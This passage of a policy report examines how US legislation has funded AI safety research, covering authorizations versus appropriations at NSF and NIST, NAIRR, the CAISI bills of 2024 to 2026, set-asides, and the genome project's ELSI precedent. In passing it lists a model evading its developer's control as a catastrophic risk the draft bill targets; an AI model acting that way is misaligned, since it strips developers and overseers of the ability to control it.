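Federal spending on AI research as a whole still grew. A national security commission estimated that federal agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2023, an interagency group counted about $3 billion, including $1.8 billion for research with AI as its core subject, according to Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*. The two bodies may have counted different things, and agencies were keen on AI regardless of the act.

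No one can say how much of the growth went to safety. The act requires a yearly report to Congress that breaks down AI spending by agency, but not by subject. It also created an advisory committee to judge, among many other things, whether the initiative adequately addressed safety and balanced its funding well. Without a figure for safety research, the committee had little to judge by. Asking for that figure would have taken almost no effort, and advocates might have found it more useful than the word "trustworthy".

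### The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, mostly to subsidize factories, so the Commerce Department could start spending without another vote. For the science agencies, it mostly authorized spending, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which had backed the act, pointed out this difference five months after it passed.

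The act appropriated $200 million to NSF for training microelectronics workers, in yearly installments of $25 million and later $50 million that do not expire. NSF listed the $50 million in its fiscal 2026 budget. The act also authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, but Congress has not felt bound to appropriate that amount.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Provided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
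| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion, including a $1.0 billion supplement | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion, of which the president canceled $0.2 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Undecided: $4.0 billion requested, $7.0 billion in the House committee's bill | 21% or 37% |

From 2023 to 2026, Congress authorized about $62 billion and provided less than $37 billion.

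The best year was the first, when Congress added a one-time supplement that did not count against its overall spending limits and NSF's budget rose by 12 percent. The act had recommended a 35 percent increase, as the physicists' society APS noted. According to Inside Higher Ed (2024), Congress and President Biden settled a debt-limit dispute in May 2023 by agreeing to hold non-defense spending flat. Congress did not repeat the supplement. For fiscal 2025, Congress never finished its regular spending bills and extended the 2024 levels for the whole year.

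By the fiscal 2026 negotiations, hardly anyone was arguing over the authorized level. The administration had asked to cut NSF's budget by 57 percent, and Congress settled on a cut of nearly 4 percent. Supporters of science could reasonably call that a victory, though it left NSF with less than half of what the 2022 act had authorized.

The proposals for 2027 extend the decline. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). The bill's $7 billion for NSF would be a 20 percent cut, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Senate committee's November draft allows more spending, with $81.1 billion for the whole bill, about $6 billion more than the administration requested.

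NSF may also be slow to award the money Congress provides. By mid-April 2026 it had awarded 613 grants in the fiscal year, about a fifth of the usual number at that point, and about a third of the usual dollar amount, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) reported that the lag had persisted into late June, when Representative George Whitesides suggested that political appointees in the White House science office were part of the reason.

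Earlier competitiveness laws also authorized large increases for NSF. A 2002 law authorized its funding to rise to $9.8 billion in fiscal 2007, but Congress provided $5.9 billion that year. Two more laws, in 2007 and 2010, set lower targets, which Congress also missed in the regular budget. After inflation, NSF's 2025 appropriation was only $195 million higher than its 2003 appropriation.

NSF reached its target under the four laws only in fiscal 2009, when the economic stimulus law gave it an extra $3.0 billion and took it well past the authorized $7.3 billion. It fell only about 4 percent short in fiscal 2003 and 7 percent short in 2008. Like the stimulus, the 2023 supplement came from outside the regular budget, but it still left NSF 17 percent short. Arguments about competitiveness have won votes for targets more reliably than they have won the money to meet them. NSF might have received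 even less without the four laws, and there is no way to know. Still, the record weakens one premise of the case for packages, that lawmakers are readier to fund AI when they see it as a matter of competitiveness.

The 2022 act contains little on AI safety, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on what is there. One provision, in the U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence*, directs NIST to continue its work under the 2020 act and to expand its scientific staff and research facilities. An addition to NIST's AI statute lets the agency set up testbeds for robust and trustworthy AI, including ones for finding the conditions in which a system fails, malfunctions or becomes open to attack. A modern model-testing program would fit comfortably under that clause. The testbeds are optional, like the measurement research in the 2020 act.

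The act did not set new authorized amounts for NIST's AI work. The old amounts ended with fiscal 2025 and have not been replaced, so the $55 million for 2026 has no corresponding authorized amount.

NIST's overall budget is no guide to its safety work either. In fiscal 2023 the agency's appropriation was $103 million above the level authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. But $395 million of it was earmarks, money for particular projects chosen by members of Congress. Without them, the appropriation was 19 percent below the authorized level.

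### The National AI Research Resource

The 2020 act set up a twelve-member task force, with four members each from government, universities and private organizations, to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that would give researchers shared computing power, data and tools. This inexpensive provision has outlasted most of the act's funding targets.

The NAIRR Task Force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would go to computers, data and other resources, with a new $750 million investment every two years to keep the equipment up to date. An organization to run the resource would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million. The plan gave no figure for safety research, though it named AI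 safety among the fields that would benefit, along with auditing, testing and bias reduction, and made trustworthy AI one of the resource's four goals.

Congress did not fund the plan. NSF instead began a pilot in January 2024, using computing time and other resources that federal agencies and technology companies contributed. In report language for fiscal 2026, the Senate committee set aside $30 million for the pilot and the House committee set aside $25 million. The higher figure is about 7 percent of the plan's average yearly cost. A bill to make the resource permanent got as far as a committee vote in 2026.

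NSF initially favored safety in the pilot, limiting the first call for proposals to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Topics included testing models, making them easier to interpret and defending them against attack. The first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included work on AI safety and deepfake detection, as well as medical diagnosis and materials. Later calls opened the pilot to many other fields.

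Some of this program should count as safety research, but far from all of it. Much safety research needs access to large models and the hardware to run them, which few universities can afford, and for some projects a grant of computing time may be more useful than a grant of money. But university labs can use the same processors to look for hidden flaws in a model or to make one more capable.

A reasonable approach is to count the share of computing time that goes to projects whose main aim is to make AI systems reliable and controllable or to test whether they are. If that share were a fifth, $6 million of a $30 million program would count as safety funding. The fifth is only an illustration, and the actual share depends heavily on which projects count. Deepfake detection is harder to include because it mostly concerns people misusing systems that work as intended. Interpretability research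 is easier to include, although it can also help developers build stronger models.

The first call also shows that an agency can steer a general program toward safety without a separate budget line, since NSF did so by choosing the topics. NSF later widened the topics just as easily, so a count from the first year would be a poor forecast of the third.

### The Senate's roadmap of 2024

By early 2024 the gap between authorized and actual science budgets was widely known in Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* put the combined gap for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science at more than $8 billion. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties proposed a way around it in an AI policy roadmap, which called for at least $32 billion a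 year for non-defense AI research, roughly ten times the 2023 level. According to AIP, the target came from the national security commission on AI, which in 2021 had urged Congress to double such spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

The senators wanted to use emergency appropriations, which do not count against spending caps. That was sensible given the history of NSF's budget. The request was also very large, and Schumer added that defense would need a similar amount on top of that.

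The list included safety, but not prominently. The priorities included a research effort across many agencies, data for scientific AI, NAIRR, the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, and prize-like "grand challenges". The item on NIST, as Tech Policy Press quotes it, covered AI testing, the AI Safety Institute and the agency's backlog of building repairs, without a separate amount for each. Separately, the senators recommended testbeds and evaluation tools at the Energy Department for threats from AI-assisted biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

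Schumer stated the main purpose in the Congressional Record, where he described the money as a surge "to secure America's dominance in AI". He called innovation the group's North Star, by which he meant both breakthroughs and innovation that makes AI sustainable. Some of the experts who had advised the senators disagreed that the two were in balance. Fortune (2024) reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House official who had helped write the Biden administration's principles for AI, felt "betrayed" after taking part in good faith.

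The roadmap left the details to the Senate's committees and also needed the House's support. Congress never provided the surge and instead funded fiscal 2025 at the 2024 level. For that year, Congress labeled $234 million for NSF's construction account as emergency money, which got it past the spending caps. But the label also gave President Trump a way to refuse that one item in a law he had signed. In March 2025 he decided that the money did not meet an emergency need and canceled it.

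The same four senators had made a much smaller request in January 2024. In a letter described in Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), they asked for $10 million in that year's spending bill to establish the institute. The roadmap's yearly target of $32 billion was about 3,200 times as large. Two years later, the fiscal 2026 deal designated up to $10 million for the center under its new title. In the smaller request, the senators had specified a recipient and an amount, and had sought the money through a bill that Congress had to pass in some form. The larger request had only a target. This one pair is limited evidence, since $10 million is easier to find than $32 billion under any arrangement. But the comparison is fairer for safety research than the totals suggest, because nobody knows whether the institute would have received even $10 million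 of the $32 billion.

### Canada's package

Canada's AI package specified the amount for safety from the start. In April 2024 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced C$2.4 billion for AI as part of that year's federal budget. About C$2 billion was for computing power, C$200 million for bringing AI to market through regional development agencies, and C$100 million for helping smaller companies use it. A new AI safety institute got C$50 million over five years, the same as a program to retrain workers whom AI might displace.

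Safety's share was therefore about 2 percent of the package, or C$10 million a year. This money was easier to trace than the funding in the American laws. The institute opened in November 2024, with one stream of research run through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, and another through the government's National Research Council.

The government's bill to regulate AI died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, but the institute continued. This is consistent with the idea that a modest research program can pass as part of a package even when a regulatory scheme can't pass at all.

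The Canadian case is only partly a model for Congress. In a parliamentary system, the government that writes the budget normally has the votes to pass it, and losing the vote would usually bring an election, so an amount announced in April is much closer to an appropriation than anything in the Senate's roadmap was. Congress could still follow Canada in naming a separate amount for safety. Readers of the Canadian budget could see that computing had forty times as much as safety, and could object. Nobody could make the same objection to the 2020 act, because no such figures existed for it.

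### What authorizations achieved without the money

Judging by NSF's budget, authorizations are mostly worthless as a source of money, and advocates who spend years getting safety research into one for the funding are mostly wasting their time. The share of its authorized funding that NSF received fell every year. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* listed the authorized levels but requested less than a quarter of those amounts.

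But the two laws did other things, and the risk framework is the clearest example. Congress told NIST to work on one within two years, and NIST published it in January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline. The framework remains voluntary, but later proposals have been able to build on it. U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), a bill drafted that March, would require federal agencies to use the framework by adding a section to the 2020 act. Because the framework already existed, the bill did not have to create a standard or assign an agency to write one.

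The laws also provided for offices and staff, though not always the money to pay for them. The 2020 act required a White House office to coordinate federal AI work. The office opened in January 2021 and could borrow employees from other agencies. Borrowed staff are a weak basis for an office, but they can start work before Congress appropriates money. The later instruction to expand NIST's scientific staff gave the agency a legal basis for requesting more people, but it did not oblige Congress to agree.

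NAIRR is probably the best evidence that an authorization can lead to money. The 2020 act didn't fund any computers, but it created a task force that wrote a costed plan, and within about three years of the act NSF had a pilot running. By 2025 both appropriations committees were specifying amounts for it. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the resource permanently, cites the task force's recommendation in its findings. Some of this would surely have happened anyway, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created widespread demand in Washington for AI programs. Even so, the task force had a detailed proposal ready two months later, when few competing programs had one.

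Authorized sums also give advocates a number to ask for. *FASEB Updates CHIPS and Science Act Factsheet* (Randolph, 2025) reports that the biologists' federation FASEB was still updating its factsheets on NSF's authorized levels in December 2025. Those levels seem to have had some effect in the first year, when Congress passed the supplement and included nearly half a billion dollars for regional technology hubs that the act had authorized. Since then, any effect on NSF's total has been hard to see, perhaps because a target that is double the actual budget stops being credible.

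Even support from appropriators does not guarantee funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the Senate committee's decision to fund NIST's full request for fiscal 2025 in its memo *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). Congress never completed that bill and instead passed a stopgap that carried forward the previous year's terms.

For safety research, the mandate has probably mattered more than the money. The initiative that the 2020 act created expires in January 2031, and its funding authorizations ended in 2025. But Congress wrote NIST's AI duties into the agency's governing statute with no end date, so NIST must still keep the risk framework up to date even if Congress doesn't renew the initiative or its funding.

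## The Great American AI Act and the separate bills taken from it

Congress has not given CAISI itself any such duty. The Commerce Department set up the center, and a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. In 2024, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute, members of the House and Senate introduced two bills to establish it in law, but both failed.

The House bill, H.R. 9497, would have authorized $10 million for a single year, allowed up to 15 special hires and ended the center after six years. The Senate bill, S. 4178, allowed 30 hires and did not specify an amount. Both relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the $10 million insufficient but said it gave "some security" that the center would have funding in its first year, although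 an authorization does not itself provide money.

Two years later, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to put the center into law by both routes in the same month. He included it in a very large package written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and in its own bill. This is the closest comparison of the two routes because the sponsor and the center were the same.

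### What the draft contained

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before it is introduced. The 269-page draft covered teacher training, labor statistics, fraud penalties and liquid cooling as well as AI safety. It would also have put NAIRR, the shared computing program for researchers, into law. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors drew on several existing bipartisan bills, including a 2026 version of the Senate bill that had failed in 2024.

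The US House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. Any money appropriated would "remain available until expended", which would protect it from a pocket rescission.

The draft, the broadest of the bills, also offered the center a source of money that did not depend on the appropriations committees. CAISI could charge fees to large AI developers and to the auditors it licensed, keep the money in its own Treasury account, and spend it "without further appropriation". The fees could not exceed the center's costs, but those costs included its general work as well as its oversight of audits, so CAISI might have been able to charge AI companies for some of its testing and research.

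None of this money was reserved for safety research. The draft gave the center's director 27 duties, only one of which was a general instruction to do "studies, evaluations, and research" on advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Several others were closely related, such as developing ways to test AI systems and supporting attempts to break them. But the director also had to list occupations that needed AI training, study how agencies could use AI against fraud, and compare foreign competitors' progress with America's. The draft said the director "shall" carry out all 27 duties, whereas the research in the 2020 act was optional, but the draft did not divide the money among them.

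The $100 million would also have to cover CAISI's new work as a regulator. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. These risks would include help with making weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. These developers would also have to hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would write many of the detailed rules and review the audits.

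In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate how people used AI after its release, and general laws would still apply to developers. The draft justified this preemption by calling AI development a matter of international competitiveness.

CAISI's legal existence and the auditing system would also end after three years, whereas H.R. 9497 had proposed six years for the center. Supporters of safety research were therefore being asked to accept a temporary limit on state laws in exchange for a temporary federal center, and Congress could later renew the limit without renewing the center.

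### Preemption as the price

Most of the opposition to the draft was about preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". His group was running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, even though her draft had the largest authorization for CAISI anyone had proposed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said the draft did not justify preemption.

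Unions and consumer groups were harsher. The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union answered with a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in the group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). Some Republicans also disliked preemption, which Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called a "non-starter". The technology trade group NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to the audits, which it thought could expose trade secrets.

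None of these objections concerned the $100 million. Branch even worried that the law would be "just words on paper" without enough federal staff to enforce it.

Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the draft. One of them, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, argued that fifty different sets of state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the draft the best-written federal AI bill so far and said people worried about AI should give it more attention.

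In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a catastrophic risk researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

He supports the framework because AI may raise very serious national security problems within ten years, and perhaps within two. If so, the government may have to intervene heavily, and he argues that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to do it. It cannot build the expertise it would need in a few days or months, so it should start now. By this argument, funding CAISI would be worthwhile even if its early work was poor, because the country would have an institution to expand in an emergency.

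Bullock objected to the uncertain reach of the preemption clause. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent for interpreting it. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI content. It also said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought it would be reasonable to replace only those three safety laws with similar federal rules, and that most AI safety advocates would support this or stay neutral, but he expected courts to read the clause more broadly.

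The clause resembles the harmful rider in the earlier voting example, but how harmful it is depends on how much someone values state laws. An advocate who cared only about research money might have accepted the draft, since state rules for developers do little to fund research. Most of the safety groups wanted both research and rules, and they did not think a possible $100 million a year in funding justified giving up the rules.

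*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concluded that the preemption clause had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress.

### The bills that passed committee

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the package might have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The sponsors therefore divided it by subject. In Krutz's study, packaging helped bills get around committees, but party leaders did much of the packaging. Bullock describes Obernolte and Trahan as relatively junior members without evident support from their leaders. A package that starts with such members may have to get through more committees than a small bill.

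On June 25, three weeks after the draft's release, the House Science Committee approved a group of AI bills, some of them older than the draft. One of the older bills was Obernolte's CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), which dated from 2025 and would make NAIRR permanent. The committee approved it 29–0.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The committee approved it 29–0 as well. The bill left out the draft's preemption and duties for developers, but would require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more money and authority.

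The committee's members wanted the center to do more, and several seemed to want to give it more money. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew another that would have let the center hire more technical experts.

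The House Science Committee gave the center more work without authorizing more money for it. According to the committee's record, members approved, by voice vote, new provisions on interpretability research, standards for AI agents and the tracking of AI systems that do AI research on their own. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment that would have authorized appropriations and the repayment of loans, but it too was withdrawn.

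Support for a larger budget continued after the vote. At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government was competing with private companies for people who could test AI models. Obernolte replied that the center would probably need closer to $100 million a year. Lofgren had already said at the committee meeting that she would have supported his amendment.

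### The $20 million ceiling

The sponsor, the chairman and the senior Democrat all favored more money, but the bill kept the lower figure. Transformer's explanation is that a House procedural rule prevents an introduced bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. For CAISI the ceiling was $20 million, the same amount H.R. 9363 would authorize.

Transformer reports that the rule stopped the funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the committee's record lists them as withdrawn, and Roll Call describes Obernolte offering his. The ceiling could still be why he withdrew it. Babin told the committee to authorize CAISI in a way that would "not undermine future progress on the bill". He may have worried that a larger sum would break a House rule, or simply that it would lose votes on the floor.

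Obernolte's explanation that he did not know the right amount is less convincing as the full reason. The committee didn't know that $20 million was right either, and he still argued for $100 million a month later. He may well have expected to settle the figure closer to a floor vote, as he told the committee.

The ceiling could also affect later spending bills. The administration's 2027 request would give CAISI roughly $26 million, which is more than H.R. 9363 would authorize. House rules let a member object to an appropriation above the authorized level, although the House often waives those rules. Advocates who accept a low ceiling to get the center into law might therefore give its opponents a reason to keep its budget low.

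### Did separation win votes and lose money?

The center got a unanimous vote on its own and no vote as part of the package, which is some evidence that separating safety research from a package helps it win votes. Its authorized funding was $100 million a year in the draft package and $20 million in the separate bill. This is weak evidence that separation reduces funding, because the gap mostly comes from comparing a draft with an introduced bill.

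| Proposal | Authorized for the center | Total | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9497 (2024) | $10 million for one year | $10 million | Did not become law |
| S. 4178 (2024) | No sum | None | Did not become law |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | $100 million a year for three years | $300 million | Discussion draft only |
| H.R. 9363 (June 2026) | $20 million a year for six years | $120 million | Approved by committee, 29–0 |
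| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | No sum; creates a different office | None | Introduced |

Obernolte made H.R. 9363 smaller than the draft and removed preemption. Removing preemption seems more important for winning votes, since most opponents had attacked it. A package of all the draft's research and education provisions, without preemption or new duties for companies, might have done just as well.

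The FRONTIER Act helps separate the two explanations. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 as a narrower bill with the draft's rules for developers. It would still override some state laws, but only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill after this change, according to Capitol Releases. By mid-September the bill had still not received a hearing. So a separate bill did not ensure quick progress when it contained disputed rules, but narrowing the preemption won over at least one opponent.

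The unanimous vote is also weak evidence of whether H.R. 9363 could become law, because no one on the committee had a strong reason to oppose a small, voluntary testing center that the administration also supported. Getting time on the House floor was harder, and none of the bills approved that day had reached the floor by mid-September. At that point, H.R. 9363 appeared to have enough votes to pass but had no date for a floor vote. This supports the claim that small bills struggle to get floor time, and weakens the claim that safety research needs a package to win a majority.

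The evidence on money is weaker still. If Transformer is right about the ceiling, it applied to introduced bills. The Great American AI Act was never introduced as a single bill, and its sponsors could write any figure in a discussion draft. Had they introduced the whole package, the same rule would presumably have applied, although House leaders can waive rules for a bill they want to pass and might do so more readily for a major package than for a minor bill about one center.

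The July legislation also suggests that it was easier to put the $100 million in a draft than in an introduced bill. The FRONTIER Act gave many of CAISI's planned duties to a new under secretary of commerce but authorized no appropriations for the office, according to another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The office would also have very limited power to charge fees. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on companies' safety plans and on licensing auditors, without the special hiring powers in the draft. Obernolte therefore introduced only $20 million in funding for AI oversight that summer.

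The draft's $100 million was for a regulator that would license auditors and review their reports, while the money in H.R. 9363 was for a voluntary testing center. Although the draft authorized five times as much per year, it would not necessarily have funded five times as much research.

Both figures were authorizations rather than appropriations. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supported the draft, said in its launch statement that he was already seeking more money for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 spending bills (Obernolte's office, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). He did not need either authorization to pass first.

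### The bills of late 2026

Saxena reports that in September Obernolte suggested rejoining the separate bills for a single House vote in December. This could combine the advantages of separate bills and a single package, since each committee would already have approved its part and the House would need to find time for only one vote. But if the bill for developers were included, the dispute over state laws could return with it. The latest reports show neither the separate bills nor a new package becoming law.

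Senators also could not agree on what to include in a package of AI bills, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, postponed a July vote, according to the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. He planned to take up children's online safety in September instead.

By December, attention had shifted to three bills that would regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ in who would do the testing, which affects how much of it the government would have to pay for.

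The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on licensed outside organizations for testing. Most federal money under those bills would presumably go to overseeing the testers, so testing could grow a great deal without much growth in the government's own research. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. The government would need to employ many more people with the skills of CAISI's staff, and Congress would need to fund their pay. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave time to hire the evaluators if Congress provided the money early enough.

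All three would create demand for better tests, and so perhaps for research on how to build them. But requiring the tests would not guarantee funding for that research, and a busy regulator might assign its staff to urgent cases instead.

None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan announced that change to the FRONTIER Act on November 19, two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Her plan would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, but a week later she had not yet released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

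Dropping preemption removes the part of the June draft that its critics most disliked, but Obernolte had wanted preemption in return for accepting federal rules and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to it. By early December he and Trahan were still talking, but he had not formally joined her revised bill. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), but ending debate normally takes 60 votes. President Trump can also veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might slow the industry. Democrats may therefore have to offer something else for Republican votes, or bring preemption back in a narrower form.

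The committee problem will also return in January. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then expires, so Obernolte's 29–0 votes will not carry over and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, which might make a package easier to handle. But by late November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

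## A fixed percentage for safety inside a larger budget

Sponsors who reintroduce their AI bills in January will have to decide again how much to authorize for safety research. Instead of naming a sum, they could use a set-aside, which reserves a fixed percentage of a larger budget for one purpose. A set-aside is a compromise between a package and a separate line. The safety money rises and falls with the rest of the AI budget, so supporters of that budget help defend the safety money, but the agency may not spend it on anything else.

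Safety funding equals the percentage times the larger budget. Five percent of a $400 million AI research budget is $20 million, the same amount H.R. 9363 would authorize each year for the federal testing center.

| Larger budget | 5 percent set-aside | Fixed $20 million line |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cut by 28 percent, to $288 million | $14.4 million | $20 million |
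| Doubled, to $800 million | $40 million | $20 million |

The fixed line stays at $20 million only if Congress doesn't change it. Congress could also combine the two rules and reserve 5 percent or $20 million, whichever is greater. Safety research would then get at least $20 million after a cut and still grow with the budget, though after a very deep cut this would leave less money for the other programs.

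A set-aside looks best when the larger budget is growing quickly. Available estimates show that federal spending on non-defense AI research tripled between fiscal 2020 and 2023, so a 5 percent share would have grown from about $50 million to $150 million without anyone having to request an increase. A set-aside looks much worse at an agency like NSF, whose budget the administration wants to cut by more than half.

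The rule also ties safety funding to the rest of the AI budget. At 5 percent, each extra dollar for safety comes with $19 for other AI research, which someone who wants AI to advance more slowly may consider a bad trade. The government's AI budget is also a poor guide to how much safety research the country needs. Companies build the most advanced systems, so a cut to NSF's AI budget would shrink the set-aside without making those systems less dangerous.

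### The genome project's 5 percent

The first set-aside of this kind in a major American science program came with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who ran the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the set-aside at a press conference in October 1988. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the worry behind it partly to eugenics, which had given American states a rationale for mass sterilization. Another worry was that employers and insurers might use genetic tests to turn people away.

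Watson's program paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, a field now known as ELSI. Most of its grants went to ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, so it was not safety research in the AI sense. But it was similarly a small sum for studying a technology's consequences inside the budget for developing that technology.

The share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Energy Department, the project's other main American funder, had not planned to set aside a share until then-Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Gore said the department's decision would signal "whether you are really taken seriously or not". The department settled on 3 percent.

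In 1993 Congress turned NIH's practice into law, setting the share at "not less than 5 percent". Accounts of the law differ on what the 5 percent applies to. Dolan and colleagues say it applies to the budget of NIH's genome center. The center's successor, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), has given two other answers. NHGRI (2014) applies it to NIH's budget for the Human Genome Project, while NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) applies it to the institute's extramural budget, meaning its money for outside researchers. The choice can make a large difference to the amount. If an institute kept a quarter of its money for its own laboratories, 5 percent of the extramural budget would be only 3.75 percent of the total.

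The program's funding has grown with the institute's budget. It received $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 and $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, about fifteen times as much before adjusting for inflation. Between 2018 and 2021, the institute's extramural budget rose from $391 million to $437 million, and the program's share stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 percent. The institute has treated the minimum set by Congress as roughly the right amount to spend.

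Early funding doesn't seem to have grown faster than the supply of projects. The first year's sum was small, the percentage rose in steps, and by September 1991 the center had funded 25 grants and ten conferences. Relabeling seems to have been a smaller problem than in the later cases, probably because a separate office awarded the money through its own grant competitions.

Over three decades the money created an academic field. It has paid for research centers, for training young scholars (about $4 million in 2020), and for thousands of articles and books. Dolan and colleagues write that before the program there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology and what to do about them. They also credit the research with helping to bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms for genetic studies, and NIH's rules on sharing genetic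 data. It is hard to say how much the research contributed to the 2008 law, which came 15 years after Congress set the minimum.

The main criticism was that steady funding gave the program little influence over policy. According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a 1996 commentary in *Science* expressed reservations about the program's "blurry mandate". Journalists covering the program during the genome project found conflicting views. Hoke's *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* described its influence as growing, but Benowitz's *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* reported that Paul Billings of Stanford thought it had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena".

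Watson may not have wanted the program to have much influence. Lori Andrews, a law professor who led its advisory group, reported hearing him say he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". On another occasion, he said the program "kept us from being attacked". Some insiders regarded its share of the budget as a political tax that let Watson get on with the sequencing.

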